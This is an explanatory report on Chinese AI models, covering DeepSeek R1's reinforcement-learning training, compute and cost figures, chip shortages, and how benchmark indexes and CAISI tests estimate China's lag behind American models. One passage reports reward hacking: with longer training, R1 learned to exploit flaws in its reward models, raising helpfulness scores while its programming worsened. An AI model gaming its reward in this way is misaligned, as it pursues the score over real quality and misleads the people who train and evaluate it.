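Suppose a group has eight answers, all in the right format, of which two are correct. The mean reward for correctness is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of correct answers more probable and those of wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. A correct answer therefore counts for more on a hard question than on an easy one. If six of the eight answers had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only +0.58. If all eight had been correct, or none, the group would have provided no training signal for correctness.

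GRPO limits how far a single update can change an answer's probability. It also penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, uses a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO saves memory and computation by leaving out that network. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a small model, the older algorithm came close to GRPO once the researchers had tuned it carefully, so GRPO's main advantages are these savings and its ease of use.

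During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. (The first version of the paper gave the final figure as 71.0 per cent.) Accuracy reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. The model's responses also grew longer. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as the model rechecked its steps more often.

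R1-Zero's gains built on what its base model, V3, had learned in pretraining. The pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek says some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model had already seen many worked solutions, and reinforcement learning made it much more likely to produce good ones. Leaked test questions are a smaller concern. DeepSeek removed text that shared ten consecutive tokens with a test question, though it concedes that this filter misses paraphrases. The base model also scored only 15.6 per cent before reinforcement learning, so it was not simply reciting memorised answers.

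R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read, however, and mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek returned to V3's base model and trained it in several stages. The table shows the results on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of everyday requests in which an OpenAI model judges the answers.

| Model | Training from V3's base model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
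| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable questions | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | About 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 87.6 |

R1 was barely better than R1-Zero at mathematics but far better at answering ordinary requests. Much of that improvement came from the last stage of training, which also matters most for the model's values. No program can check whether advice is good, so DeepSeek trained two networks to score general answers. One learned helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. The other learned safety from 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe under DeepSeek's guidelines. R1 was therefore trained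 partly on an earlier DeepSeek model's judgments of what is helpful. The company used these scores only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, and its helpfulness scores kept rising while its programming got worse.

### How much computation the models needed

Researchers estimate the computation for pretraining by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the algorithm works out how to correct it. For DeepSeek-V3, this gives

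6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The rule leaves out some of attention's operations. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion operations per token instead of the rule's 222 billion, which would raise the total to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The rule gives similar results for the other large open models of 2025, using the developers' figures. The figures for GLM-4.5 come from *GLM-4.5* (2025).

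| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 | 23 | 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

American developers used far more computation to train their models. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in 2022, at about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It estimates that Grok 3, released by Elon Musk's company xAI a month after R1, took more than 10<sup>26</sup>, at least thirty times as much as DeepSeek-V3. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3 are uncertain because their developers did not publish the details, but even if they are two or three times too high, both models took more computation than DeepSeek-V3.

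The comparison with Llama is the most reliable because Meta published its figures. Llama and V3 trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Training V3 therefore took less than a tenth of the computation, and it performed better in DeepSeek's tests. Nearly all the reduction came from V3's mixture-of-experts design.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

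DeepSeek calculated the costs of V3 and R1 by counting the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on training and assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
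| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The figure for V3 is plausible. Dividing the estimated 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the hours of pretraining gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its rated speed with 8-bit numbers, which is normal for a large training run. If DeepSeek had hidden most of the computation, the numbers would probably not fit together so well. But the token count and the chip-hours both come from DeepSeek, so the check shows only that they are consistent with each other.

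The $5.6 million covers one successful training run. DeepSeek says that it leaves out earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, the cost of running the model for users, and the training of the R1-series model that supplied reasoning examples for V3's post-training. The figure is based on a rental price, so it doesn't show what the company spent on equipment. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network alone for a cluster of 2,048 chips costs about $9 million. The fair comparison is with the computing cost of one American training run, and V3 was still cheap by that standard. In January 2025, many people mistakenly compared the $5.6 million with an American company's whole budget for developing a model.

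Post-training accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of V3's chip-hours. Changing a finished model's behaviour therefore takes far less computing power than building the model, both for the developer and for anyone who downloads the weights.

### The shortage of chips

In 2022 the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits. The H800 is as fast as the standard H100 at the kinds of arithmetic used in AI, but it exchanges data with other chips in the same server at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. In 2023 the United States banned sales of the H800 to China as well.

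Slow connections between chips greatly slow down a mixture-of-experts model, because its tokens constantly travel between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over eight servers and limited every token to experts on at most four of them. The system sends a token once to each server it needs, then forwards it inside that server, where connections are about four times as fast. The limit therefore cuts the maximum number of slow transfers per token from eight to four. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. It removed the server limit in V4 after redesigning how it divides work between chips.

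The rules also limited how many chips DeepSeek could get. It designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that it installed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". Imports remained unreliable after V3. Nvidia made a weaker chip, the H20, for China but sold none there in the quarter it reported in August 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

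Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. They are weaker than Nvidia's, whose B200 moves data between memory and processor almost twice as fast as the Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The greater problem is how few Huawei can make, because China produces little of the high-bandwidth memory they need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. Nvidia's total output of computing power in 2028 would therefore still be about a hundred times Huawei's.

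The shortage shows in the size of data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, that runs on Ascend chips. In November 2026 it had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about 141,000 by early 2028. The world's largest site in August 2024, run by Google, had the power of about 80,000 H100s, so by this measure Horinger is more than two years behind. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s across all its data centres, about twenty times as many as Horinger.

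Even so, Horinger has roughly forty times the computing power of the cluster that trained V3, and could in theory repeat V3's pretraining in a day and a half. Chinese companies therefore now have enough chips to train a model like V3, but the shortage still limits how many experiments they can run, how large their next models can be and how many users they can serve. The efficient methods only partly make up for this, because DeepSeek published them and American companies can use them on many more chips.

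The balance could shift if the United States sold more chips to China. Three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues against such sales.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with the weights can count a model's parameters, layers and experts, as outside researchers did with Kimi K3. Training methods are harder to verify, but other groups can try them on their own models, and many have with GRPO. Readers usually have to trust the developer's figures for training tokens and chip-hours.

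Comparisons with rivals are the least trustworthy part of these reports, even when every score is accurate. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) compares the model only with others that answer without extended reasoning. In one programming test, Moonshot ran Claude 4 Sonnet but not the stronger Claude 4 Opus, because Opus was too expensive. DeepSeek had trouble accessing OpenAI's o1 from China and copied o1's scores from OpenAI, so o1 and DeepSeek's model were not tested under the same conditions. *GLM-4.5* ranks its own model third overall, but its developers chose the tests and the competitors. For *GLM-5* (2026), they added a programming test they had made themselves. Outside testers later got results for DeepSeek V4 that did not match the company's. Admissions of weakness are easier to believe, such as Moonshot's statement in *Kimi K3* that its model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

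The reports reveal least about training data. DeepSeek gives the size of V3's text collection and says that it is mostly Chinese and English web pages and e-books, with an increased share of mathematics and code. It does not list the sources, so readers cannot tell, for example, how much of the text came from Chinese state media or which political subjects DeepSeek filtered out. The report therefore does not help separate the effects of V3's pretraining text from those of its post-training.

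## Composite benchmark scores and the gap in months

Independent groups estimate how many months Chinese models are behind by taking the best Chinese model's score on a composite of many benchmarks and counting back to when an American model first reached it. That interval is the capability lag. Most estimates since 2025 fall between three and eight months, though one index has given less than two. The estimates differ partly because the groups use different tests and partly because they use different start and end dates for the interval.

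### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A plain average of test scores is fair only if every model has taken the same tests, and over several years that is impractical. Leading models now get nearly full marks on the tests that separated them in 2023, and the models of 2023 would fail most of today's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gets past this problem with item response theory, a technique that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each language model has one number, its ability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope a. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is then

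expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, models with abilities of 145, 150 and 155 should score 50, 62 and 73 per cent. With a slope of 0.3, they should score 50, 82 and 95 per cent. The steeper benchmark separates models near 145 very well, but it can't distinguish a model at 165 from one at 175, because both would score almost 100 per cent.

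Software finds the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores, so nobody has to decide how much each benchmark should count. Epoch AI requires a model to have results on at least four benchmarks. Some results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. To reduce the effect of this, Epoch AI also includes results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. It rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero.

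Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. When the index began, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

The software fits all the scores at once, so new results also change the scores of old models. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table, 146.8 in one from around the end of that year and 147.3 in one from May 2026, while GPT-5 stayed at 150 by definition. Calculating a lag therefore requires both models' scores from the same table.

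### A lag of 100 days or seven months

Epoch AI found that Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones on the index from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. The gap was widest in the spring of 2024. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until that May, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. To calculate the average, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on each day and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.

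A reasoning model Alibaba released in summer 2025 shows how the count works. The figures are from Epoch AI's table for the end of that year.

| | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 25 July 2025 | 20 December 2024 |
| Released | 25 July 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| Score | 145.3 | 146.8 |
| Confidence interval | 141.9 to 148.4 | 144.5 to 148.8 |

Just before o3 came out, the best American model in the table was an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 144.0 points. Alibaba's model beats that. The American frontier moved past Qwen's level with o3, and Qwen arrived 100 days later. (Epoch AI's reported minimum of four months is slightly longer, perhaps because it used an earlier fit of the scores.)

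However, the lag is 217 days, or a little over seven months, if counted from o3's announcement in December. The longer figure is better for comparing when each company could build such a model, and the shorter one for comparing when people could use it. But Epoch AI scored the April version of o3, so the longer figure is valid only if the December version was just as good.

The scores are also uncertain. The two models are only 1.5 points apart and their confidence intervals mostly overlap, so Qwen may have been o3's equal. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate allows for this uncertainty by drawing many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculating the index for each. It counts a model as having caught up if the model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. By that rule, Qwen might count as level with o3 or even with Grok 4, an xAI model that had 147.4 points and was 16 days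 old, and the lag could be close to zero. A lag calculated from one pair of models is therefore rough, and an average over several years is more reliable.

### Did any Chinese model of 2025 pass o3?

No Chinese model had reached o3's level in the table for the end of 2025. The highest Chinese scores were 145.3 for both Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Qwen3-Max, 145.1 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 144.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Chinese developers came close to o3's level within 100 days and then stayed just under it for five months.

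The May 2026 table differs slightly, with DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5 and o3 at 147.3, a tie under the one-point rule. DeepSeek had not changed the model, but Epoch AI had added new results and recalculated the scores, which moved V3.2 closer to o3. The first Chinese model to score above o3 in that table is Kimi K2.5, at 148.2. Moonshot released it on 27 January 2026, more than nine months after OpenAI released o3.

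People who quote a short lag and people who quote a long one are therefore often measuring different things. One measure is the time between an American model first reaching a level and China's newest model reaching it, which was 100 days for Qwen in July 2025. Another is how long an American level has gone unmatched. At the end of 2025, o3's level had gone unmatched for 259 days, by the scores of the time. The first measure is usually taken on the day a Chinese model comes out, when the lag is smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so counting only release days makes China look closer than it is most of the time. Epoch AI's daily average avoids this.

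Likewise, Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score on 20 April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5 came out. But it was only five months behind American models that day, because the first of them to exceed K2.6's 151.6 points was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025.

The measured gap also depends on the tests. According to the LessWrong post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models had not matched OpenAI's o1 after 11 months on the tasks it examined. On Epoch AI's index, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had already scored higher than o1 by then.

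### Artificial Analysis's two indexes

Artificial Analysis publishes a better-known score, the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average with weights set by the firm. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The heaviest tests count for 15 per cent each. In one, the model works through business projects that span several weeks and involve thousands of files. In another, it answers 3,000 factual questions and loses points for guessing when it does not know.

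A weighted average is easy to understand, but the result depends heavily on the weights. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated that short programming problems and work with tools made up 58 per cent of the version of the index in use in July 2026. The writer considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability. Artificial Analysis itself recommends it as the most useful single comparison of models.

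Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index cannot be compared, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests that have become too easy. The top score fell from 73 to about 50 when version 4.0 came out in January 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, dropped one and changed the weights. Even a minor update in August, which introduced new grading models, raised scores slightly. Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 points that month, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 had only 58 in October.

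The drop from 67 points for Kimi K2 Thinking to 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show that Moonshot's models got worse, because the two were scored on different versions of the benchmark. The gaps between models can't be compared across versions either. At the start of 2026, the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, was nine points behind GPT-5.2, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In October, K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader, but the tests had changed in between, so a point no longer represented the same difference in ability.

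Artificial Analysis has a second score, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time. The firm's *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate, like Epoch AI's index, but based on the firm's own tests. This method avoids the jumps between versions.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Before Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, American officials and executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, Axios reported. K3 seemed to refute them. Its lag ranged from just over one month to six, depending on the index and the way of counting:

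| Index | Way of counting | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | From the American models just above and below it | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Intelligence Index | From trend lines through many models | 2.9 |
| Progress Index | From the first closed model to match it | 3.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | From the American models just above and below it | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | From trend lines through many models | 6.1 |

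The Progress Index figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and counts the gap up to the day Moonshot published the weights. The other figures come from scaling01, who counted up to K3's launch 11 days earlier. For the Epoch index, scaling01 had to estimate K3's score from the few results available, and put it at 155.5 (interval 153.9 to 158.2).

K3 did best on the kinds of work that the Intelligence Index favours and was much weaker in advanced mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 got about 39 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems, while the best American models came close to 90. The same article reports that K3 led a ranking of web page code based on human votes. Because K3's results are so uneven, no single number of months can describe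 its gap with American models. The essay *On Kimi K3* points out that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's broader index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

Extending the trend lines into the future widens the disagreement. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01's lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but on the Epoch index they never do. Both forecasts assume that the trends of the past several years will continue unchanged, so neither is very reliable.

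In October, K3.1 Pro came closer to the top with 55 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In the meantime, American companies had released stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests. We cannot tell from the two gaps how much each change contributed to the widening.

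Raschka avoided this problem by using the Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points and K3.1 Pro had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. For the same two models, the lag is 64 days if counted to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and 52 days if counted to 23 October, when people could first use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service.

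### The gap between open and closed models

Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones, as do many other estimates quoted as China's lag. The gap between open and closed models is similar to the gap between Chinese and American ones because most of the best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, but the two can differ. If Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max turned out to be better than K3.1 Pro, China's lag would shrink but the open-model lag would not. If an American company published a better open model than K3.1 Pro, only the open-model lag would shrink. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in Raschka's comparison, was 177 days behind the frontier. Since K3.1 Pro is both Chinese and open, his calculation does show that China's lag on that index is at most 93 days.

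The difference was larger in earlier years, when Meta published some of the best open models. Its Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, by Raschka's count. Models like this help explain why Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, while Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over nearly the same period.

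Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind closed models from January to May 2026. This estimate uses the lenient rule, which counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed model in 5 per cent of the random samples. The lag is six months if the best estimate of the open model's score has to be higher than the closed model's. The average difference in score was eight points. If the early relationship of five points per doubling of METR's time horizon still held, the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open ones could.

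Estimates of the trend conflict. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb reports that the lag of open models on the Intelligence Index fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's two averages rise slightly, from three months to four, but they cover periods of very different length. If progress speeds up, the difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. *On Kimi K3* puts K3 at least four months behind, and more likely six, and notes that this is less than before but that "the months are denser now".

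### Training for the tests

Developers know which benchmarks people watch and can train for them by collecting similar problems and adjusting the model until its score rises. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, the indexes make the gap look smaller than it is.

The best evidence for this comes from tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI accepts that open models probably train for public benchmarks more aggressively and that its estimates may understate their lag as a result. (CAISI's own tests of a Chinese model also gave a lag of about eight months.)

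However, the study has only about 110 results, and the private tests may cover different skills from the public ones. If the private tests contain more of the long, practical tasks that American models are good at, open models would do worse on them even if nobody had trained for the public tests. The study therefore supports adding a few months to the public estimates, but exactly how many is uncertain.

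Combining many benchmarks gives some protection against models being trained for the tests, because it is harder to train for forty tests than for one. Artificial Analysis also uses some private questions, including 657 office tasks that a model must complete with business software. They count for only 5 per cent of its Intelligence Index.

### Tests that become too easy

Once leading models get almost everything right on a test, a weaker model can match their scores just by reaching the ceiling. An index made up of such tests would show the gap closing even if it were not. Replacing old tests restores the differences, but it also makes the index no longer comparable with earlier years.

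Item response theory handles tests that have become too easy better than a plain average does. When two models both score 98 per cent on a test, that test adds little information about which is better, so the estimate depends mostly on harder tests. This works only if both models have been run on enough hard tests, and new models often haven't. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* instead divides the history into eras, starting with 2022 to 2024, and uses different benchmarks for each. This gives a fair picture of each era but no single scale across them.

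### Stronger models that the public cannot use

Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that American companies may have reached a given level earlier with models they had not released. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to it, but its staff had been using a version since 24 February. Using Anthropic's published results, scaling01 estimated that the model would score 161 on the Epoch index, more than five points above Kimi K3. On scaling01's trend line, a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

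Adding Mythos Preview, a much better model, to the index would not change K3's lag, though, because the lag depends on when an American company first had a model as good as K3. Evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI had a model of K3's level well before releasing one would lengthen the lag. The public knows of such a delay with o3, which OpenAI released 117 days after announcing it.

Chinese companies also finish their models some time before releasing them. The lag between released models therefore understates the lag between laboratories only if American companies wait longer, and scaling01 thinks they do, because they test more thoroughly for safety and worry about how regulators will treat models with dangerous abilities. The longer wait could add a month or more to the lag between laboratories. It would not affect the lag between released models, which are the only ones whose values outsiders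 can compare.

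## Tests by government institutes

Government institutes in the United States and Britain run Chinese models themselves, using some secret test questions, so their results depend less than the composite indexes do on developers' published scores and on tests that developers can prepare for. CAISI, the American institute, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026. In July it rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a somewhat shorter lag in cyber tasks, which involve finding and exploiting flaws in software. Both institutes belong to governments with an interest in the outcome, so their methods deserve scrutiny.

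### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more.

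CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November and published the results in December alongside scores for the earlier models. The scores are the percentages of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
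| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

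DeepSeek's models improved quickly in practical work. Between R1 in January and V3.1 in August, their score on SWE-bench Verified more than doubled, while their score on MMLU-Pro rose by only 1.5 points. R1 was already close to the best American models on MMLU-Pro, so that test could show little of the later progress or the remaining gap. V3.1, released in the same month as GPT-5, scored less than one point below it on MMLU-Pro but more than 33 points below it on Cybench.

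CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored almost 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and about seven points higher on each mathematics test, but no higher on Cybench. It also beat gpt-oss on every benchmark except Cybench. Small differences in the table mean little because some of the tests are short; OTIS-AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

### From single tasks to an overall score

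For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined the results into one score using item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's index. CAISI applies it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gives every task the same slope, so the chance of success depends only on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which here works out at e<sup>θ − δ</sup>. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on how far apart their abilities are. CAISI reports ability on a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds:

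ratio of odds = 10<sup>difference in points / 400</sup>

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14, times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 to 1, a 93 per cent chance of success. The table gives the same calculation for the other models.

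| Model | Score, with 95 per cent interval | Odds compared with V4's | Chance of solving a task that V4 solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 14 times | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 times | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 times | 43% |

The same odds ratio can mean a large or a small difference in percentage points. On a hard task that V4 solves 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61 per cent of the time, a difference of 51 points. On an easy task that V4 solves 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99 per cent of the time, a difference of nine points.

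These percentages apply to a single task, but most benchmarks mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose both models always solve a third of a benchmark's tasks and never solve another third, and V4 solves half of the rest. V4 would score 50 per cent and GPT-5.5 only about 64. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every subject. This fits V4 poorly, because it matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but solved less than half as many cyber tasks.

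To convert scores into a lag in months, CAISI drew a straight trend line for each country through the models that had set a new national record. The American line was about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and gave equal weight to five subjects: cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 did badly in cyber and abstract reasoning, so giving more weight to mathematics and science would have shortened the lag.

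### Why V4 looked better in DeepSeek's report

According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's results on nine benchmarks explain most of the disagreement.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
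| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

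On the last six benchmarks, V4 was never more than seven points behind GPT-5.5, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four of them. CAISI's tests therefore support DeepSeek's claim in science and mathematics. On the first three, which DeepSeek's report did not include, V4 was 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5. DeepSeek could not have included PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, because CAISI built the test and keeps it private.

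V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test, SWE-bench Verified, and 34 behind on the private one, PortBench. Much of this mismatch is likely because weaker models from either country can get close to the leaders on well-known tests but fall further behind on harder ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model with a similar overall score to V4, shows almost the same pattern, with 73 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 41 on PortBench. DeepSeek may also have trained V4 for the public tests. V4 did badly on the cyber benchmark, which is public, but these figures cannot rule out such training, because OpenAI may have trained its small model for public tests too.

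Scores also depend on test conditions. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', which CAISI attributes to its instructions, its software tools and its limit on the tokens a model may use.

CAISI found a similar mismatch when it tested GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, against 61 per cent for Opus 4.8, and concludes that it was significantly weaker on that test than even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI still judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released on 16 June.

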